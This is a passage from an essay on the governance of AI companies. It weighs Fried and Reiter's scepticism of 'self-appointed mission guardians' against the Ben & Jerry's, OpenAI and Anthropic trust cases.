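Fried and Reiter have gone furthest in applying corporate-governance research to these companies, and they are sceptical. They call the people who control such bodies "self-appointed mission guardians" and find one earlier case, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who could override the owner to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value in the following months, as investors and American states reacted, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to the brand there. The directors' decision had brought about the outcome they opposed. Fried sees OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman in the same way, since Altman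 returned and the directors and researchers most worried about safety left.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the fall in Unilever's share price surely had other causes. No one knows whether those researchers would have stayed if the board had done nothing. Companies such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey have also long worked under foundations or trusts. Fried and Reiter reply that the conflict with investors is much more severe at OpenAI, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*. That seems fair, because a chocolate company seldom has to choose between its profits and the safety of people who never bought its products.

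They would prefer to let investors remove the guardians, as they understood Anthropic's investors could. Fried argues that guardians who fear removal will push the company in the direction they favor without going too far, and so avoid a collapse like the one at OpenAI. This would probably make the arrangement last longer. But investors would be most likely to remove guardians when a precaution was very expensive, and the Trust exists for those decisions.
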